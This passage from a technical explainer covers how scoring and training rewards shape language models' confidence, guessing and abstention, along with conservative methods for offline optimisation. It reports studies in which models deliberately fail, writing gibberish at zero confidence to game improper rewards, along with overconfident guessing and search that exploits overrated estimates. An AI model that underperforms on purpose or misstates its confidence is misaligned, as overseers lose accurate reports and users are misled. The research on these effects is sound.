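where W is the number of possible wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. In the example, the second and third terms are 0.5% and 1.5%, so a model with δ = 0 must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only a million statements, the third term is 12% and the guarantee shrinks to under 8%. The error rate assumes that people come up as often as they do in the training text. Questions about obscure people would produce more errors.

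The proof rests on the idea that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them:

1. Mix true statements from the text with an equal number of random false ones. Classify a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements.
2. Each false statement that passes has a probability above 1/E. The more of them pass, the more often the model must write falsehoods.
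3. A calibrated model gives its low-probability statements the same total probability as the text does. True statements are too few to account for much of this total, so if many true statements fail the test, the model must be giving the missing probability to false ones.
4. Adding the two kinds of mistake shows that the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in classifying.

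When a person is absent from the training text, no method can distinguish their true birthday from a false one, so classification errors are unavoidable.

The proof needs calibration only at the cut-off of 1/E. The calibration error there, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their actual share of the text. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is also the slope of the log loss as the model scales those probabilities up or down together, so if δ is not zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss. Błasiok and colleagues made the same argument about adjusting a model's reports. It suggests that training with log loss will bring δ close to zero.

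### Calibrated as a writer, overconfident as an answerer

Calibration forces a language model to state falsehoods even when its probabilities correctly reflect its uncertainty. This happens because log loss scores the probabilities of all the possible answers, but the user sees only one answer drawn from them. For a person whose birthday it has never seen, an ideal predictor gives each date a probability of 1/365, or 0.27%. The model then picks a date at random and writes "10 September", and the reader can't tell that its probability was 0.27%.

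A system could use the same probabilities but answer only when the best date has a probability above 50%. It would output "I don't know" for this person, and its confidence in the answers it did give would still be calibrated. But its output would match the training text poorly, because people who write about birthdays rarely write that they don't know them. A model therefore has to give up calibration as a text generator to answer questions honestly.

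Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A database of questions and answers that replied "I don't know" to everything else, for example, would never hallucinate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) calls hallucination mathematically inevitable for all language models. One of its proofs lists every possible model and constructs a set of correct answers that differs from each model's output on at least one question. The proof counts every output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". It shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but it doesn't rule out a model that declines the questions it can't answer.

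### Guessing never scores worse

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero. Guessing is then a dominant strategy, because a right guess earns a point and a wrong one scores the same as not answering.

Better calibration doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Even if a model correctly estimates that its guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, guessing still raises its expected score. Over 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that guessed would on average score about 2.7 points and make about 997 false statements, while a model that abstained would score nothing and make none. The gain is larger on multiple-choice tests. With four options per question, a model that can answer 60 out of 100 questions scores 60 if it abstains on the rest and 70 on average if it guesses.

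In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) grade each answer to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, gives the results for two of the company's models. The last three rows of the table rescore these results with different penalties L for a wrong answer.

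| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, L = 0 | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, L = 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Points per 100 questions, L = 3 | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the ranking. With a penalty of one point (L = 1), even the more cautious model scores below zero, because only 46% of the answers it gave were right. These error rates are not typical of everyday use, because most of the questions were chosen only if they made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*.

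Kalai and colleagues looked at how ten popular benchmarks score abstention. Nine of them, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Several of the nine also use language models as graders, and these graders sometimes accept wrong answers that sound right.

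### What training for correct or popular answers does to confidence

A benchmark only measures a model, but reinforcement learning often uses the same scoring as a reward. Suppose answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance. If the model gives A with probability q and B otherwise, its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is largest at q = 1. This is the linear score again, with the model's probability of choosing A in place of its reported confidence. A base model that has learned to give A 70% of the time will earn more by always giving A, so its answer probabilities will no longer match its chances of being right.

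Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after pretraining but less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

Training on human preferences can have a similar effect. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows each model before and after preference training, in which it learns to produce responses that raters or other models prefer. Overconfidence is the average probability the model assigns to its chosen option on multiple-choice questions, minus its accuracy. The score is the average points per short factual question when the prompt asks the model to abstain below 75% confidence and each wrong answer loses 3 points.

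| Model | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 0.18 | 0.26 | −0.79 | −0.28 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.10 | 0.24 | −0.92 | −0.80 |
| SmolLM3 | 0.16 | 0.25 | −1.08 | −0.94 |

Overconfidence rose in all four models, while their multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the increase, so preference training seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it. The scores improved in every case but stayed below 0, the score for always abstaining. A model can therefore become more overconfident in its option probabilities and still lose fewer points through wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that preference training reduces some false answers, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

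### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the benchmarks that developers already compete on. Each question would specify a confidence threshold t and the penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t) points. A right answer would earn 1 point and "I don't know" would earn 0. The formula gives a penalty of 3 at t = 0.75, although the preprint lists it as 2.

Many human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers and told candidates the rule in advance. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will score higher under some penalties and a bold one under others, so developers comparing models would have to agree on one correct penalty. Stating the penalty in each question removes that need, because the best policy is always to answer when the chance of being right is above the stated threshold.

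The *Nature* paper tested the idea on SimpleQA. Its published code gives four leading models all 4,326 questions, with different instructions about abstaining.

All four models scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A score below zero at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the models were instructed to answer only if they were more than 75% confident. According to Moon, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough.

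Other models have hardly responded to stated penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested eleven leading models on school mathematics, medical exam and graduate-level science questions. They stated penalties of 1 to 100 points for a wrong answer, allowed abstention and asked for the highest expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% of questions right and 10% wrong loses an average of 9.1 points per question. The four models in the *Nature* experiment may have responded more because SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, which could make ignorance easier to notice than a mistake in reasoning.

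Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't undo a habit reinforced over thousands of training steps. They did change the habit by penalizing wrong answers in the training reward.

A model may abstain often without responding to the threshold. In Moon's main experiment, twelve versions of the four open models answered 500 trivia questions with a stated threshold of 75%, and they abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the stricter threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. A developer who tested one threshold with one wording could easily have mistaken the effect of the wording for caution.

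To follow the rule, a model must estimate its chance of being right and compare it with the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its true chance of success. Moon tested the comparison separately by showing each model its own answer and stating the probability that the answer was correct. The models' decisions still barely depended on the threshold.

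A developer can compare the model's confidence with the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct, used labeled questions to convert the response to a probability, and gave the answer only if that probability was above the threshold. With this method, the share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The probability estimate was less reliable on unfamiliar questions. When Moon fitted the conversion on one trivia collection, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, the system answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than it would have by always abstaining.

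### How much the scoreboards explain

Even models from the same developer can differ greatly in how often they guess. When o4-mini failed to answer a SimpleQA question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 99% of the time and otherwise abstained. In the same situation, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave a wrong answer 33% of the time.

Two models with the same guessing rate can make very different numbers of errors. If both guess on half of the questions they can't answer correctly, the one that gets 90% of all questions right makes 5 errors per 100 questions, and the one that gets 40% right makes 30.

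Accuracy-only benchmarks may push developers towards models that guess, but they don't force developers to build them. Most public benchmarks reward only accuracy, yet OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini and abstained on two-thirds of the questions it did not get right. OpenAI also concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The causal link between scoring and guessing is much stronger when the training reward itself gives 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention, and developers can change that reward without waiting for the leaderboards to change.

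Some of the pressure to guess may come from users. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that preference training can treat abstention as unhelpful. If raters can't check a fact, they may prefer a plausible answer to "I don't know", and new benchmark rules would not change their ratings. A user may also want a guess. Somebody stuck on a crossword can check a suggestion against the grid, so a wrong one does little harm and o4-mini's extra right answers are useful. For a nurse asking about a drug dose, the penalty for a wrong answer should be closer to 99. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users.

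Even a model that followed stated thresholds perfectly would need a default for questions that don't state a threshold, and current models often default to answering. When Moon's prompts mentioned neither a scoring rule nor abstention, the open models abstained on only 4% of questions on average. They got between 35% and 61% right when told never to abstain.

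## Reward schemes that pay language models for honest confidence

A developer who controls the training reward can ask a language model to state its confidence along with its answer, and score both. Damani and colleagues call their version RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model reasons about a question, answers it, describes what it might have got wrong, and ends with a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

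y − (q − y)².

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At zero confidence, both earn 0. These rewards are the same as in the answer-or-abstain bets when every threshold is equally likely.

### Why better answers earn more

Let p be the probability that the answer is right. The expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The expected reward is therefore

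p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so an honest report earns the most, p² on average. Since p² grows with p, the model also earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right. With honest reports, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence. The table shows results on HotpotQA and averages over six other datasets of trivia, science, mathematics and common-sense questions.

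| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In the table, the model trained only for correctness has a calibration error of 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 elsewhere. These figures equal its error rates, so its calibration error was the same as if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

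The separate confidence model is a second network of the same size, trained with log loss to predict whether the first model's answers are right. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA and matched it in a similar experiment on mathematics (both 0.10), but it requires training and running two large models.

Most of RLCR's improvement comes from the reward, not the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty in the same way, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose to 0.09, still far below the correctness-only model's, and its responses became less than half as long.

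### When failing on purpose pays

RLCR's guarantee depends on the balance between the point for a right answer and the Brier term. With the Brier term alone, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right scores −p(1 − p) on average. This is highest, at 0, when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model can rarely be certain of being right, but it can always write gibberish and report zero confidence. That scores better than a serious answer with a 70% chance of being right, which averages −0.21.

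Adding a point for a right answer may not be enough. If the developer doubles the Brier term to emphasize calibration, an honest report earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative when p is below 0.5. With one point for a right answer and ordinary log loss, it is negative when p is below about 0.65.

| Average reward for an honest report | p = 0 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
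| Brier score alone | 0 | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| One point, Brier score (RLCR) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| One point, doubled Brier score | 0 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| One point, log loss | 0 | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |

Tan and colleagues tested these incentives in July 2026 by training Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small open model, with each reward. They used two sets of math problems, BigMath and DeepMath, and HotpotQA with and without missing paragraphs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

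| Questions | Correctness only | RLCR's reward | Doubled Brier | One point, log loss | Brier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA with gaps, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 20.2 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA with gaps, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary HotpotQA | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 0.0 |

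Accuracy collapsed on every dataset when the model was trained with the Brier score alone. With the doubled Brier score, the loss of accuracy on HotpotQA with gaps closely matched the theory. Compared with correctness-only training, the model lost about 15% of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. A developer who looked only at average accuracy could miss these uneven losses, particularly if training was improving the model in other ways.

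The other datasets fit the formula less well. On BigMath's hard questions the model was right only a third of the time, so failing on purpose should often have earned more reward, but accuracy barely changed. On DeepMath the model gave up completely, although its 53% accuracy on the easy questions means that some must have been worth answering. This may be because a model that has stopped trying no longer makes the serious attempts that would have earned more. The formula shows which behavior earns more reward, but Tan and colleagues leave open when training will produce that behavior.

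By the end of training, some models were replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which to a user is an abstention. The doubled Brier score in effect sets an answering threshold of 0.5. Some developers might want one, but those who only mean to improve calibration risk setting it by accident. The DeepMath result also shows that the model may not apply the threshold selectively.

### Conditions for a safe scheme

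Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues proved that for smooth schemes, honest reports and serious answers are both among the best policies exactly when two conditions hold:

1. f′(c)/(1 − c) equals −g′(c)/c at every confidence, and this common value is never negative.
2. At the lowest confidence the model can state, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

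The first condition is the one for a proper scoring rule, with the common value as the weight on the bet at threshold c. The second keeps a model from gaining by answering wrongly on purpose. The average reward for an honest report is p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p). Under the first condition, its slope is f(p) − g(p), so a better chance of being right raises the average reward as long as right answers get more reward than wrong ones at the same confidence. That gap never narrows as confidence rises, so it only needs to be checked at the lowest confidence.

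At zero confidence, RLCR gives 0 for both right and wrong answers, so it only just passes the check. The doubled Brier score gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it fails. Log loss also fails, because its penalty for a right answer at zero confidence is unlimited and no fixed bonus can offset it. A developer who prefers log loss can limit confidence to between about 0.5% and 99.5% and multiply the loss by 0.19. Tan and colleagues tested this version and found no sign of deliberate failure.

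### Choosing which way the errors lean

Safe schemes can still differ in whether they penalize overstated or understated confidence more. Tan and colleagues arranged several from overconfident to underconfident, with correctness-only scoring at the overconfident end and RLCR's reward in the middle. The scheme at the underconfident end gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

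The schemes in between have long formulas, but their weights on the answer-or-abstain bets are simple. A constant k sets how unevenly each scheme weights the bets, and the table uses k = 4. The last column shows the penalty for reporting 0.9 divided by the penalty for reporting 0.5 when the true probability is 0.7.

| Scheme | Relative weight on threshold t | Overstating compared with understating |
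|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | None | No penalty for either |
| Overconfidence-4 | 1/(1 + 4t) | 0.8 |
| RLCR's reward | 1 | 1.0 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 1/(5 − 4t) | 1.7 |
| Cautious end | 1/(1 − t) | 2.8 |

The cautious schemes put more weight on high thresholds, where only a confident model answers. In the experiments, the schemes made models more cautious or more overconfident, as intended. On BigMath, correctness-only training gave the most overconfident model, and an extreme version of the overconfident scheme (k = 1,000) gave a slightly less overconfident one. RLCR's reward and the scheme at the cautious end both gave well-calibrated models. Tan and colleagues saw similar trends on the other datasets and with two other small models, except for one model that often failed to follow the required answer format.

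This way of building in caution has limits. Under all of these schemes except correctness-only scoring, a model maximizes its expected reward only by reporting the true probability, so the lean toward caution should shrink as the model improves. Caution may also lower accuracy, even under a scheme that is safe in theory. On DeepMath's easy questions, the most cautious scheme reached 33.1% accuracy, compared with 49.5% for Underconfidence-4 and 51.1% for RLCR's reward.

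### Stating a threshold or averaging over thresholds

Another approach is to state a confidence threshold for answering in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks, and train the model to follow it. Wu and colleagues tried this in December 2025 with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems. For each question they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and told the model it would lose t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

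The model learned to abstain, but it abstained about equally often at every threshold. It even declined too many questions at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. Wrong answers became rarer as training went on, but raising the threshold did not improve the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

Wu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence, and averaged the reward over all thresholds. Weighting every threshold equally gives RLCR's reward, while putting more weight near 0 and 1 gives a form of log loss with limits on the stated confidence. A third design used the critic, a second network that some reinforcement learning algorithms train to predict the reward from the text so far. Training minimizes the critic's squared error, so its final prediction can serve as a confidence. The table gives results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The last column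 is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training, stated | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Correctness only, stated | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Average over equally likely thresholds, stated | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Average with more weight near 0 and 1, stated | 36.4% | 0.17 | 0.85 |
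| Correctness only, critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 |

With only 100 problems, the differences among the last three rows may not be meaningful, but all three are far better calibrated than the first two. The critic's good result shows that the information needed for calibrated confidence was available during ordinary training. However, the critic's predictions carried over to trivia questions less well than stated confidence did.

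Averaging probably works better because each attempt provides more information. Under a stated threshold, an attempt shows only whether answering was rewarded at that threshold, while the averaged reward scores the model's stated confidence against all thresholds. Averaging also lets a program, rather than the model, compare the confidence with the threshold, which Moon found models do badly.

The same reward can train a model to state its confidence in each step of a solution, even when the developer can check only the final answer. Wu and colleagues combined the step confidences into one number for the reward. Multiplying them turns ten steps at 80% each into 11% for the whole solution, which could be a fair overall figure even if 80% was too high for most of the steps. Using the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to identify its weakest step. This reduced the calibration error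 for individual steps from 0.46 before training to 0.26, compared with 0.31 for multiplication.

An October 2026 study, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested stated thresholds more systematically, using Qwen3-14B on trivia questions. Its reward at threshold t was 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The researchers trained with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and tested with 0.65 and 0.85. As a control, they trained some models with the same prompts but always calculated the reward with t = 0.75. They also used log loss to train a separate selector that estimated the probability that each answer from the original, unchanged model was right, and showed only answers whose estimate was above the threshold. The training questions came from TriviaQA, which is a separate collection from NQ-Open.

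| System | TriviaQA score | TriviaQA questions answered | Wrong among those answered | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Trained, reward follows the threshold | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Trained, reward fixed at t = 0.75 | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 |
| Original model, filtered by its own calibrated confidence | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
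| Original model, filtered by the selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |

Reinforcement learning made the model abstain much more often, but there is little sign that the model learned to follow the stated threshold. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions answered fell by 2.0 percentage points with the matching reward and by 2.2 points with the fixed one. The matching reward scored better in two of three training runs and worse in the third, so the difference could be chance. Each run used only 504 questions, and longer runs might have done better.

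The selector's advantage on TriviaQA was consistent across all three runs. It took about two hours in total to train, compared with 24 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs. But on NQ-Open, every system in the table scored below 0, the score for always abstaining.

### How the training algorithm can undo a sound reward

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, can turn a proper scoring rule into an improper one. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one. From each score, it subtracts the group's average, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the model more likely to produce responses whose adjusted scores are positive.

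Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that the division causes overconfidence. To see how, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, one response in a group of two reports 0.7 and the other 0.9, and the reward is the negative Brier score.

- If the event happens, the scores are −0.09 and −0.01, so the report of 0.9 wins by 0.08.
- If it does not happen, the scores are −0.49 and −0.81, so the report of 0.7 wins by 0.32.

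On average, the report of 0.9 scores worse than the honest report by 0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04, as it should. But dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher-scoring report +1 and the other −1, however large the difference between them. The report of 0.9 then gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4, while the honest report averages −0.4. A report of 0.99 would beat 0.9 in the same way.

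In larger groups the size of the differences matters again, but a bias remains. When most reports are above 0.5, the scores vary more if the event doesn't happen. Because GRPO divides by the scores' standard deviation, it shrinks the penalties for overconfidence more than the rewards for it.

Bereket and Leskovec tested this with log loss as the reward. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, GRPO drove every prediction to the highest or lowest probability available. They also trained Qwen3-4B on data from real experiments to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The table shows the calibration errors.

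| Algorithm | Simulation | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO (subtracts the average of the other responses) | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO (subtracts a critic's prediction) | 0.005 | 0.038 |

The share of predictions on the right side of 50% was almost the same for all four, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the problem. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for the Brier score but did not train a model with that score.

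In their experiments, all the responses in a group are scored against the same outcome. This also happens in question answering when every attempt gives the same answer, so RLCR could have the bias too. Damani and colleagues used GRPO without the division, and Tan and colleagues also left it out.

Subtracting the average can remove the effect of a stated threshold, though it does no harm when the reward is for stated confidence. In the reward from *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t, where t is the threshold. If every response in a group is an answer, every score includes −t, so subtracting the average cancels it and the threshold has no effect on what the model learns from that group. The threshold matters only in groups that contain both answers and abstentions, and a model that rarely abstains will produce few of them. The study notes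 this weakness but does not show that it caused the inconclusive results.

### Training reasoning and confidence separately

RLCR gives one reward to the whole response, so the same reward trains both the solution and the stated confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that this makes the goals of accuracy and calibration interfere with each other. They reason that right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so making right answers more likely also raises average confidence, which an overconfident model needs to lower.

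Damani and colleagues prove that there is no such conflict at the optimum, so any interference must arise before training reaches it. Ma and colleagues may also overstate the interference, because their formula for improving calibration treats the model's accuracy as fixed, although higher accuracy would itself reduce overconfidence.

One study trained Qwen3-8B with several methods and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 60.4% with correctness-only training and 56.5% with RLCR. But the correctness-only model's accuracy fell to 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, so much of the gap may come from this requirement.

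One method has the model state its confidence after its answer and rewards the two parts separately. The solution earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and only this reward affects how the model learns to write solutions. The confidence loses points for its distance from a target, which combines whether this attempt was right with the share of all eight attempts at the question that were right. That share is less noisy than a single outcome.

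This method reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with errors of 0.139 for RLCR and 0.372 for correctness-only training. When Ma and colleagues trained both parts together instead, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the calibration error doubled to 0.258. Training them separately therefore seems to help, whether or not their explanation is right.

The reward for confidence is less sound. It uses the absolute distance from the target, and Tan and colleagues point out that this is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving a problem and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then about 0.85 for a right attempt and 0.35 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell which kind of attempt it has made, it earns the most reward on average by reporting the median target, 0.85, instead of its actual chance of being right, 0.7. The group's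 share also adds no information when all eight attempts give the same answer, because it is then 0 or 1.

A developer could keep the rewards for the solution and the confidence separate, and use the Brier score only for the confidence. If the Brier score alone rewarded both, the model would have an incentive to fail deliberately, because it could write gibberish, report zero confidence and get a perfect score. Separate rewards remove that incentive because the solution earns nothing from the Brier score.

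## Making value and reward models pessimistic about the unfamiliar

The lesion classifier receives whatever photographs patients bring, but other systems choose their own inputs by scoring many candidate treatments, designs or texts with a learned model and picking the one with the highest score. This search favors candidates that the model overrates, so errors that would rarely matter in a classifier can determine which one is picked.

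### How search finds the errors

Suppose a hospital compares many treatment plans that would each raise a patient's recovery score by 10 points. A model estimates each plan's benefit without bias, but with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest estimate will be above 10 points.

| Plans compared | True benefit of the chosen plan | Average estimate for it | Upper limit on that average |
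|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 13.1 | 14.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 15.0 | 16.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

The last column uses a bound proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026). If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the average overstatement is at most σ√(2 ln K), where K is the number of candidates and σ is the standard deviation of the errors.

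Every plan in this example is equally good, so the hospital is only disappointed. The search does harm when the model's errors are larger for unfamiliar plans. Suppose 900 plans resemble past treatments and have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while 100 are unfamiliar and have errors with a standard deviation of 4. The highest estimate will be about 13.2 among the familiar plans and about 20 among the unfamiliar ones. The search will nearly always choose an unfamiliar plan, and would usually do so even if those plans were really 5 points worse.

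The drift towards the optimal constant solution gives little protection here, because a search needs to find only one exception, such as an adversarial input.

### Conservative Q-learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. A value function Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and following the policy afterwards. In offline reinforcement learning, the system learns this function from fixed records, such as doctors' past decisions, and cannot try anything new. Training usually minimizes the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target

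reward received + γ × Q(next situation, the policy's action there),

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards.

The target uses the Q-values of actions that the policy favors because their Q is high. The model then learns any overestimate in the target. If each step adds 1 point of overestimation and γ is 0.99, the total is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 points.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, counter this with the loss

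α × [average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions] + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)².

All the averages are over situations in the records. The first average lowers the values of actions the policy would choose, and the second raises the values of actions the doctors took. The two cancel out for an action that the policy and the doctors choose equally often. The last term is the usual prediction error, and the constant α sets the strength of the pessimism.

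A one-step problem shows the effect. If the model can adjust the value of each action separately, the loss is lowest at

Q(a) = average recorded reward − α × (policy's share of a / recorded share of a − 1).

Suppose doctors gave a standard dose to 90% of patients and a high dose to 10%, and both doses earned an average reward of 10. The policy being evaluated gives each dose half of the time. With α = 1, the standard dose gets a value of 10.4 and the high dose a value of 6. The policy's average is 8.2, which is below its true value of 10, even though the standard dose's value is too high.

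If no doctor ever gave a certain dose, the formula divides by zero, and only the parameters that the network shares between actions stop that dose's value from falling forever. In the version that Kumar and colleagues mainly tested, the first average becomes ln Σ e^Q(s, a), a smooth version of the maximum. Training then pushes down hardest on the highest current values and barely changes those already low.

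Kumar and colleagues proved that, if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value in each situation in the records, averaged over the actions it might take, is very likely to be no higher than the true value. The more records there are, the smaller α needs to be. The proofs cover tables of values, linear models and some simplified neural networks, but not deep networks in general.

They also measured the gap between predicted and true values for a simulated one-legged robot. A positive number in the table means the method overestimated its policy's value.

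| Records from | Conservative Q-learning | The same without the raising term | Lowest of 20 value networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mediocre policy and an expert one | −43 | −151 | +24,050 |
| A mixture of policies | −11 | −23 | +2,470 |
| A mediocre policy | −7 | −157 | +885,000 |

Taking the lowest of 20 estimates was far from enough to stop the errors from building up. Without the raising term, the values were much too low.

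The bound concerns unfamiliar actions in familiar situations. Training never evaluates Q in situations outside the records, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may still meet such situations in use. For a patient unlike any in the records, every treatment is unfamiliar. Even if the model lowered all the treatments' values equally, their ranking would stay the same and the policy would still choose one. To make the policy cautious there, a designer needs an option with a known payoff, such as a referral, that can rank highest when the other values are low.

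### Lowering the scores of designs that the search finds

The same idea works for choosing a design, such as a protein sequence or a robot's shape, using records of past experiments. A common approach is to train a network f to predict how well a design performs, then improve a design by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing it in the direction that raises the prediction fastest.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, run this search during training to find out which designs the network overrates. Starting from recorded designs, they take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network. They then update the network with the loss

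α × [average f of the designs found − average f of the recorded designs] + ½ × average squared prediction error.

As the network changes, the search finds new designs that the network overrates, and training lowers their predicted scores too. The final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays where training has made the network pessimistic. The guarantee is again a lower bound on average, and it assumes that α is large enough and that the true objective changes smoothly. It covers designs near the recorded ones, and a longer search could leave that region.

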